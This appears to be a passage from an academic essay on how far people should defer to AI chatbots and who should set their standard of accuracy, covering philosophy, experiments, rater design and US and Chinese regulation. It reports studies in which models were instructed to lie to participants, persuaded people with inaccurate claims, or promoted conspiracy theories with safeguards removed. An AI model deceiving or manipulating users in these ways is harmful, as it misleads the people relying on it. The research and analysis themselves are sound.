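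A model's statement may not count as testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most definitions require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and that current models probably have no intentions. Bell proposes treating a model as if it were a human speaker when deciding how far to rely on it. This seems sensible, as long as we keep track of where the comparison fails.

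### Who vouches for an answer

One place it may fail is responsibility. According to the assurance view, which Richard Moran defended in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), a speaker who tells you something not only provides evidence but also takes responsibility for its being true, and you can complain if it isn't. A thermometer provides evidence about the temperature but can't take responsibility for its reading.

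If a model can't take responsibility for its answers, perhaps its maker does. The company wrote the rules, chose the truth labels and may charge for the answers. But nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, and the company seems to decline to vouch for any particular sentence, since chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

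Courts may not accept a company's refusal to take responsibility for what its chatbot says. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The case was easy because an airline can be expected to know its own refund policy.

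An AI company could vouch for its method, as the publisher of an encyclopaedia does, even though it can't know the truth about everything its users ask. It could promise, for instance, that its answers about vaccines follow a published list of sources, or that its account of the minimum wage fairly reports what economists have found. Users could then complain if it broke that promise. Without such a promise, users need evidence that the chatbot is reliable, as they would with a thermometer.

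### Replacing one's own reasons

Suppose a user does have good evidence that a model is more reliable than they are. Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's instruction should replace a person's own reasons for acting, which philosophers call preemption. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended the idea to belief. If an expert is right more often than you, overriding their verdict with your own reasons will usually make things worse.

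An invented example shows how much of this is right. A user is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions of some kind and a model about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

When the user and the model agree, the model has about a 93% chance of being right. The user should accept the model's answer either way, as Zagzebski would advise, but their own opinion should still raise or lower their confidence in it. But if the user is right 95% of the time about some matter, such as what they ate this morning, the model has only about a 32% chance of being right when the two disagree.

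Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. First, an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and an impressive record makes this easy to forget. Second, people inside a corrupt community will defer to bad authorities, and an AI system that also shapes what they read makes this harder to notice. Third, someone who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained verdict ends up understanding less.

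Lange adds that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that would warn users of a mistake. That claim is too strong for chatbots, which often express doubt, though training determines how well the doubt matches their errors.

Lange proposes instead that users weigh an AI system's output together with their own reasons. They should defer by default to a system shown to be reliable, but hold back in four circumstances. The examples in this table are illustrations.

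| Reason to hold back | Example |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable | A medical model gives a verdict on whether vaccination should be compulsory |
| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors | Tests show that a model favours one side's economic predictions |
| An equally reliable authority disagrees | Two careful reviews of the minimum wage reach opposite conclusions |
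| The user has evidence the system probably didn't consider | A patient in mid-2020 has had Covid-19 symptoms for three months |

These rules handle the usual examples well. A parent can defer to a model on whether vaccines cause autism, and nobody should defer to its verdict on the minimum wage. But a user who has never heard of the bias tests or the second review has no reason not to defer. Lange accepts that few current AI systems meet the standard for deference, partly because they don't give users the means to notice such problems.

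### What a novice can check

Alvin Goldman, whose defence of epistemic paternalism began that debate, asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually can't judge the content of an argument but may notice that one expert answers objections quickly and smoothly. Smoothness is a poor guide with chatbots, because they can argue any side fluently. Credentials are not much better, since a chatbot's nearest equivalent is a benchmark score, and benchmarks often omit contested questions. A user can find out who owns a chatbot and what the owner wants, which is useful but doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

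Track records are more promising. In Goldman's example, a novice who couldn't have predicted an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Contested questions rarely allow such a check. No single event, for example, will show everyone how the minimum wage affected jobs.

That leaves agreement, which a user can easily check by putting the same question to a second and third chatbot. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what such agreement would show. If three chatbots are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time. Three matching answers don't tell the user which case applies. Goldman made the same point about a guru's followers, whose agreement adds nothing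 if they would repeat whatever the guru said.

Disagreement is also easy to misread, and a user who took any split among advisers as a sign that the question was open would often be mistaken. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time.

Users can also open the sources a chatbot cites, but few seem to. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 people in the US. They clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Many of those visits probably concerned matters too trivial to check. More worryingly, links can reassure people who don't follow them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports a large experiment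 in which citations increased trust in AI search results even when the citations were wrong or invented.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc worry that fluent answers make people feel they know something without doing the work of judging it. This worry doesn't depend on their more disputed claim that language models form no picture of the world.

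### When nobody marks the answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether people notice that a chatbot is unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the researchers used GPT-4.5 as the adviser, told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie.

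The model argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations with some participants, and in none of them with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer in the fifth.

| Final question | Participants learned the correct answers | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
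|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the correct answers, they trusted the reliable model much more than the unreliable one. Without that feedback, the gap between the two models (38% versus 48%) could easily be chance. The bottom two rows come from a single experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 420 students to the conditions.

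In the earlier conversations without feedback, which were about questions participants felt sure of, they accepted wrong answers less often than right ones. But after rejecting the model's answer to one question, they trusted it no less on the next.

Most participants were undergraduates, the questions were hard, and commercial chatbots aren't normally designed to mislead their users. Even so, the result matters for contested questions because users never get feedback on them. Someone whose chatbot has been wrong about the minimum wage for years is in the same position as a participant who is never told the answers.

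A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. The human advisers were other members of the public who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, so the comparison doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot to a doctor. Participants already trusted the model highly in the first conversation, before it had any track record. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports another harm from AI advice, which makes people less willing to admit ignorance even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

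### Persuading people with facts

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people are more selective than this, and that a model's reasons persuade them more than its verdict. On the final question, 17% of participants adopted the model's answer when it only stated which answer was correct, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with it.

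*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found the same with political opinions. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

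Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. Techniques such as appealing to the person's moral values did worse, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

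The models' claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among a model's candidate replies. This made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to have helped. But a company that rewarded its models for persuading people would probably get more false claims without asking for them.

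Paid participants stayed in these conversations for nine minutes on average, and few people may choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long.

Facts can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

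*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the article, Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Phelan, summarising the notice, lists inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the published data. With the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%.

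*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the method works by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The original kind of conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points out of 100 in the first experiment. Neither warning people that the model would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a clear difference. But when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or arguments, the reduction was only 3.8 points. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less than others.

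This is encouraging for anyone who fears blind deference, since people who distrust AI presumably respond to what it says rather than to its authority. But most participants couldn't have known whether what it said was true. Someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing because a model explains how the photographs were lit has weighed a reason, but has also taken the model's word about the lighting.

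False claims can persuade people just as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue for or against it.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
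| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, arguments against the conspiracy theories were not clearly more persuasive on average than arguments for them, and participants rated the arguments for them as stronger. Instructing the model to be accurate made its arguments for the theories much weaker, which gave the arguments against them an advantage. Correcting participants afterwards also reduced their belief in the theories to below its starting level. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

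This is some of the best evidence for accuracy training, because it suggests that users can't be relied on to reject false claims themselves. It also shows that such training has a limit, since belief in mostly false theories still rose by 4.6 points when the model was supposed to use only accurate information. That may be partly because a selection of true facts can mislead.

### A thousand and one voters

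Deference could make every individual better informed but the public as a whole worse at deciding. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right. The expected number of correct votes is about 551, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority needs only 501, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785.

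Now suppose that all of them consult one source that is right 90% of the time, and adopt its answer. Each person's accuracy rises from 55% to 90%. But they all vote the same way, so the majority is now wrong in one vote in ten, up from less than one in a thousand.

Much of the loss in accuracy happens before everyone defers. If 100 people adopt the source's answer and the other 901 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If 200 adopt it, that falls to about 90%, because when the source is wrong, the remaining voters' slight tendency to be right can't outweigh 200 mistaken votes.

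This is an illustration, not an estimate. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: there are two options, everyone votes, all voters are equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong, and nobody's vote is influenced by anyone else's or by any shared outside factor. The theorem depends most on the last assumption, independence, which real publics don't satisfy because people watch the same news, follow the same politicians and share the same misconceptions.

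Suppose instead that each voter has a 62% chance of being right on 80% of questions, but a common misconception reduces that chance to 27% on the other 20%. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall, but the majority is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second. The majority is therefore right about 80% of the time, and this public would decide better if everyone deferred to the source.

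People may also be less competent than the example assumes. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) reanalyses a misinformation experiment in which people's private impressions were right about 51.5% of the time and an AI credibility indicator was right 75% of the time. By the same calculation, a majority of 1,001 independent people with that accuracy would be right about 83% of the time, but a majority of 101 would be right only about 62% of the time, so only the larger group would do better without the indicator.

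Whether people should take a model's word also depends on the kind of decision. Each parent decides separately whether to vaccinate a child, so a source that makes individuals more accurate helps them directly. But voters choose a minimum wage together, and no source deserves a 90% rating on the wage's effects. A chatbot that explained the studies and let users draw their own conclusions would keep their judgments more varied, though users who all read the same summary would still share its mistakes.

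### Measuring deference in ordinary use

Psychologists measure how far advice moves people by dividing the change in someone's estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If someone guesses that 60% of children have had a certain vaccine, a model's answer is 90%, and they settle on 84%, they gave the advice a weight of 24/30, or 0.8. A high weight is a mistake only if the advice isn't accurate enough to justify it. Researchers therefore need to compare the weights people give to accurate and inaccurate answers, using questions those people care about and not telling them afterwards which answers were right.

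Experiments so far have mostly used paid volunteers or students, and models instructed to persuade. A company could study ordinary use without planting any false answers. When a new version of its model answered a question differently from the old one, the company could randomly choose which users got the new version first. Researchers could then compare both groups' beliefs with those of people who had used a search engine.

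The company could also give the new answer with and without an explanation. If users changed their minds about as much without the explanation as with it, they would be deferring to the model. If they changed their minds only when given the explanation, researchers would still have to find out how many had checked the facts in it.

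## Who may set the standard of accuracy: the company, the state or the public?

Even if such experiments showed that a model deserved its users' trust, people could still ask what gave anyone the right to choose its standard of accuracy. The American philosopher David Estlund puts this question to experts who think their knowledge entitles them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing which medicine a patient needs doesn't entitle a doctor to force the patient to take it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens disagree about who the experts are.

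Estlund was writing about the power to give orders, and a chatbot that answers a question gives none. A passer-by who gives directions to the station only has to know the way. By the same reasoning, a company needs no special authority to tell a parent that vaccines don't cause autism. This is convincing for one answer to one willing user, but less so when a few companies answer the same question for a billion people, because their choice then has some of the effects of a public rule. If a government makes companies adopt its standard, Estlund's question applies in full, since the companies have to obey. A state therefore needs a stronger justification than a company does for imposing the same truth label.

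### What raters are there to do

The question of authority also comes up during training, because a company has to decide what its raters' judgments are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on behalf of the public.

Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, as the courts and the officials who certified the votes confirmed, but part of the public still doesn't accept it. The table applies Coyne's three roles to the question of who won.

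| | Extending the designers' judgment | Supplying evidence | Exercising authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company recruits | People likely to answer as the designers would | People who know how states count and certify votes | A random, representative sample of the public |
| What it asks them | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Should the model give this answer? |
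| How it treats a rater who says Trump won | As someone who has misapplied the policy, whom it can overrule or drop | As someone who is probably mistaken, whom better-informed raters outvote | As someone with a vote, which it must count |
| How it checks the labels | Against labels the designers wrote | By how far informed raters agree with each other | By whether the sample was representative, since disagreement is no sign of error |

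Coyne recommends treating raters as sources of evidence on most factual questions, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct. But he makes an exception for political controversies, and gives the example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the choice between answering and refusing calls for democratic input.

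A representative panel may well be entitled to decide whether a chatbot should discuss elections at all, but not who won them. If the panel voted against discussing them, the chatbot would withhold from users a fact that anyone can check against public records, and the people who spread doubt about the result would benefit. Coyne's exception is easier to accept for the death penalty, where there is no record to check.

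Companies have differed over what raters are for. Coyne quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the researchers said they were aligning the model "to our preferences". They tended to reject applicants for rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers wrote that year that they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, though they also discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat channel. Some instructions leave the role unclear. A rater told only to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's.

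This matters for legitimacy because a company can claim one role for its raters and give them another. If it advertises a panel that speaks for the public but removes members who disagree with its designers, the panel has no independent authority. Coyne likens this to what Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering", since responsibility for the company's decisions appears to pass to the raters. He sees some advantage in a company openly treating raters as an extension of its own judgment, because everyone then knows whom to blame, though it also means that a few designers decide for everyone.

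Language models now do some of the rating, but someone must still set the standard they apply. In a method called Constitutional AI, the designers write principles and a model applies them to possible answers. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, a body outside the company chooses the principles. The important decision is who writes the principles, because having a model apply them doesn't give them any more authority.

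### The company's claim

In the United States, a company's best claim to set its own standard is legal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choice of which posts to show as constitutionally protected expression. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argues that developers make similar editorial choices in deciding what a model should say and which sources it should rely on. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) reaches the same conclusion from cases about search engines. In one, a federal court protected the Chinese search engine Baidu from a lawsuit accusing it of censoring pro-democracy speech.

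The law is not settled. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the Supreme Court did not rule on AI training. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also left open whether a person has made an expressive choice when a language model selects what to remove.

The Baidu case also shows that editorial freedom has little to do with accuracy, since it protects a search engine that hides true reports as firmly as one that ranks them carefully. This freedom is a reason for the state not to intervene, but it doesn't show that users should accept the company's standard.

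ICLE also argues that competition keeps companies honest, because dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot. It cites Google, which quickly revised its chatbot after public criticism of ideologically charged false outputs. In that 2024 episode, the chatbot had drawn German soldiers of the Second World War as people of several races, an error anyone could see. Competition does less to correct mistakes that users can't detect, such as those in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and some users will switch to a chatbot because it agrees with them.

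### Buying a standard from a ratings company

A company can pay outsiders to judge some sources for it. NewsGuard, which ran the early test of ChatGPT described in the section on epistemic injustice, employs journalists who score news websites out of 100. They use nine published criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and whether it separates news from opinion. NewsGuard sells the scores and a catalogue of false claims to technology companies.

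NewsGuard's ratings have advantages over a private list inside an AI company. The criteria are public, NewsGuard asks a site for comment before marking it down, and a publisher that disagrees with its score knows what to dispute. But the scores rate whole websites, so they don't show whether a particular claim is true. A high-scoring newspaper may still be wrong about the minimum wage, and a low-scoring site may be the first to report unsafe tap water.

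NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results of its own tests. It publishes audits of how often chatbots repeat false claims and sells data meant to help chatbots avoid them, so a bad result also promotes its product. This interest doesn't make the audits wrong, and NewsGuard would lose customers if they were, but it is a reason to want an organization without such an interest to repeat them.

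Relying on an outside company doesn't keep politics out either. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, then a member of the US Federal Communications Commission and soon to be its chairman, wrote to Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft about their dealings with NewsGuard, which he accused of taking part in censorship.

### The state as a customer

The US government has begun to set its own standards, starting with the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told federal agencies how to carry out the order.

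The order's two principles are "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires it to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A user can therefore still ask for a speech against the death penalty.

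Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and give their staff a way to report answers that violate them. Before buying a model, an agency must ask for the developer's usage policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. It may also ask about standing instructions, content filters, tests for political bias, training that affects factual answers, and changes made to comply with another government's rules. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

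A customer is entitled to say what it wants to buy, so Estlund's question has less force here than against a law. The truth-seeking principle also suits contested questions fairly well. A model that followed it would say that vaccines don't cause autism and that economists disagree about the minimum wage.

The weakness is in the enforcement. The memo doesn't define "ideological dogmas", and the order's title mentions only one side's dogmas. The officials who decide whether an answer breaks the neutrality principle work for an elected president with political views. A company that wants government business might also find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version. The government's standard would then apply to people who never agreed to it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because companies don't have to explain why they changed a model.

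### Accuracy as a promise to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has gone further, with a theory that would cover AI companies selling to the public. An executive order of December 2025 required the agency to explain when state laws that alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models conflict with federal law. The order allowed 90 days (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), but the FTC did not publish its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July, more than three months late.

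As the law firm Steptoe sets out the argument, AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, which leads people to believe that they aim, in the FTC's words, "to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Consumers therefore expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal without saying so is probably deceiving them, whatever its motive. The FTC's example is a model secretly trained to correct what its developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary hallucinations don't count as deception, because they result from technical limits rather than a decision to mislead.

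A company can avoid the problem by telling users that it puts other goals ahead of accuracy. The notice must be prominent and persistent, and a line in the terms of service is not enough.

The FTC applies this theory to a law Colorado passed in 2024 against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems. It argues that such a law may push companies to distort accurate outputs so that results don't differ too much between groups. Reed Smith, another law firm, quotes the FTC's conclusion that "a state law that requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" conflicts with federal law, which takes precedence over state law in such cases.

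Colorado had already changed its law by then. xAI sued over the original law in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. A federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law. In May, Colorado replaced it with rules on disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions. The new rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC says in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

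The FTC (2026) announced that both commissioners had voted to publish the proposal and that the public had until 31 July to comment. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would not directly bind anyone, because a policy statement is what the law firm BCLP (2026) calls "the least binding form of guidance".

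### The best case for the FTC

A great advantage of the FTC's theory is that the agency can apply it without deciding what is true. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as unbiased but tells its raters to prefer answers that say a higher minimum wage eliminates no jobs, because its owner supports a higher one. Investigators can show that the company misled its customers by comparing the advertisement with the instructions, without knowing how the minimum wage affects jobs. Users can't make that comparison because they don't have the instructions, which an agency with the power to demand documents can obtain.

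Sayyed is mostly critical of the proposal but thinks several parts of it rest on settled law. AI companies are not exempt from the rules on deception, good motives are no defence, and small print can't cancel a prominent promise. The FTC has already acted against companies for specific false or unproven claims, for example that a chatbot could replace a lawyer or that a scanner could detect weapons.

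The theory could also protect people of any political persuasion. The FTC quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" as one of the promises consumers rely on. The same reasoning would apply if xAI had secretly changed Grok's instructions to favour its owner's views on migration. Scarso and colleagues found a large unexplained shift in Grok's answers about migration but couldn't see the settings that might have caused it.

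### Objections from left and right

The FTC's critics disagree on much else, but many worry that it would end up judging political opinions. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not "install itself as the arbiter of truth". The ACLU argues that the Supreme Court has forbidden the government to rebalance private speech, even to let every side be heard. ICLE, which shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state laws, says the proposal's phrase "left-wing ideology" suggests a concern with viewpoints rather than false advertising. It adds that American law protects most false statements, with exceptions such as fraud and defamation.

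Sayyed's objections are more technical and perhaps more damaging. He argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to count as promises, and that the FTC normally needs surveys or similar evidence before it decides that consumers read an implied promise into an advertisement. The FTC relies instead on a report that users accept over 90% of answers without checking them, which shows that people rely on chatbots but not what they believe about how companies train them. The FTC also concedes that people expect a model to balance accuracy against other goals, such as brevity, and that it is hard to say exactly where bias begins.

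The FTC's examples are one-sided. The agency treats an undisclosed aim of equity as suspect but exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, although both can keep users from getting the answer they asked for. Sayyed would apply the same rule to every undisclosed aim, requiring the FTC to show what consumers expected and that getting something different mattered to them.

He also doubts that "accuracy" has a definite meaning outside factual questions. Neither a request for advice about a marriage nor a question about the death penalty has a single accurate answer, so there is none for a company to suppress. He recommends limiting the theory to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it said it would.

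TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, points out that the FTC has shown restraint before. When the agency banned certain kinds of impersonation in 2024, it excluded false statements that didn't matter to a commercial transaction, including political ones.

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia reject the premise that a model has a neutral output that state law could distort. Developers shape a model's output through their choice of data, training methods and corrections, as the research on measured political lean also suggests. The attorneys general argue that consumers probably expect products to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. They also question the exemption for hallucinations, because developers may one day be able to prevent most of them and choose not to. Companies already make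 such a choice when they reward a model for guessing instead of expressing uncertainty.

Much of the dispute about Colorado concerns decisions more than statements. The ACLU distinguishes a chatbot's essay, which is speech, from a program's rejection of job applicants or tenants, which the law can regulate like other business conduct. It also denies that preventing discrimination makes a system less accurate. One LinkedIn program recommended men over women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for this would have brought the recommendations closer to what employers wanted to know.

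The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's looks the weakest. Sayyed and ICLE point out that a company could obey both laws by following the state's rules and telling users so, and the FTC says that clear disclosure can prevent deception. The attorneys general add that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides a state's.

These objections don't defeat a narrower version of the proposal, in which the FTC would punish a company for lying about how it trains its model, whichever side the lie favoured. But to punish "ideological" answers about the minimum wage, the FTC would first have to decide which answer is free of ideology, and it has no more right than the company to decide that for the public.

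### Governments that punish criticism

A government can also influence models made in countries where its laws don't apply. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. As a user in Australia, the Board gave the models seven kinds of request, such as to write a critical pamphlet or a limerick, or to give reasons to join a protest (Associated Press, *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, 2026).

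The models were much more willing to criticise the authorities in countries like Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, like China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused to write one against Thailand's king, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. So an Australian planning a protest in Brisbane may get less help if it is against a government that jails critics in its own country.

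Seven requests are a small sample, and refusing to write a limerick is not the same as stating a falsehood. The Board also couldn't determine the cause. Companies may have weighed legal risks, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training text.

There is evidence that state-controlled text can influence a model's answers. The Associated Press reports that researchers in a May 2026 *Nature* study asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it replied that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no sign that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models, but they expect governments to try. A developer who treats a thousand websites repeating one government's statement as independent sources lets that government help set the standard of accuracy.

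China also regulates chatbots directly, through interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Services offered to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power. Under the same measures, developers must make answers more accurate and training data more truthful and objective, write clear rules for raters, and check samples of their labels. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A second bank contains questions the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

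The demand for truthful data and the limits on political content need not conflict on most subjects, such as medicine. But when the subject is what soldiers did in Beijing in June 1989, a developer can't satisfy both, and in practice follows the limits. A legal duty to be accurate protects nobody if the state that imposes it also decides what is accurate and punishes people who disagree. The American measures can be criticized as attempts to influence what models say, but the main difference is that companies, states and campaigners can attack them in public and challenge them in court.

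### A panel chosen by lottery

If neither companies nor governments can be trusted to set the standard alone, the public might do it. A company can't survey everyone about every answer, but it could use sortition, choosing a panel by lottery so that it resembles the population, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tests what happens when such a panel supplies the preference data.

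The researchers started with a public dataset in which 1,394 raters had scored models' answers and given details about themselves. They then used a lottery to pick a panel of 145 raters that matched American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, to within about 10% of each target. They trained one copy of an open Llama model on only the panel's preferences and another on all the raters' preferences.

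A third copy learned from all the raters, but with unequal weights. Each rater's weight was their chance of being picked in the lottery, so someone from a group that the dataset lacked counted for more. If π is a rater's chance and L measures how badly the model fits that rater's preferences, training minimised

(1/145) × the sum of π × L over all raters.

This equals the average result over all the panels the lottery could have drawn.

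Sana and colleagues compared the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers five times. The results below are for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Share of rankings won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of 145 against all raters, unweighted | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
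| All raters, weighted, against all raters, unweighted | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
| Panel of 145 against an existing US-representative group of 230 | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

The order was the same in two smaller models. Encouragingly, a carefully chosen tenth of the raters did better than all of them together.

But representativeness can't easily explain the whole result. The weighted version is meant to match the average of all possible panels, yet it gained only 2 points over an even split, while the single panel gained almost 12. Part of the difference may come from luck in drawing that one panel, or from the model going through the panel's smaller set of preferences about 20 times and the full set only twice. The ranking held when the researchers cut the panel's training short, so extra training is a less likely explanation. Drawing several panels would show how much was luck.

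The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members came from the American part of the dataset. The quotas didn't include political party, so a panel could match the country in all seven respects and still lean heavily to one side on gun control. A language model judged the results rather than members of the public.

### Why a vote can't settle a fact

The experiment measured agreement with principles that Americans had voted for, which is a reasonable target for questions of value but the wrong one for factual questions, because a representative panel shares the public's misconceptions. If each of 145 people had a 45% chance of being right about a commonly misunderstood fact, and they judged independently, their majority would be right only about 11% of the time. Training a model on that majority's answers would teach it to repeat common misconceptions,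 which is the failure TruthfulQA was designed to measure.

Coyne proposes that people with relevant knowledge judge facts and that a representative panel judge matters on which no independent standard exists. This seems right, though deciding which questions go to which group is itself a ruling that someone must make.

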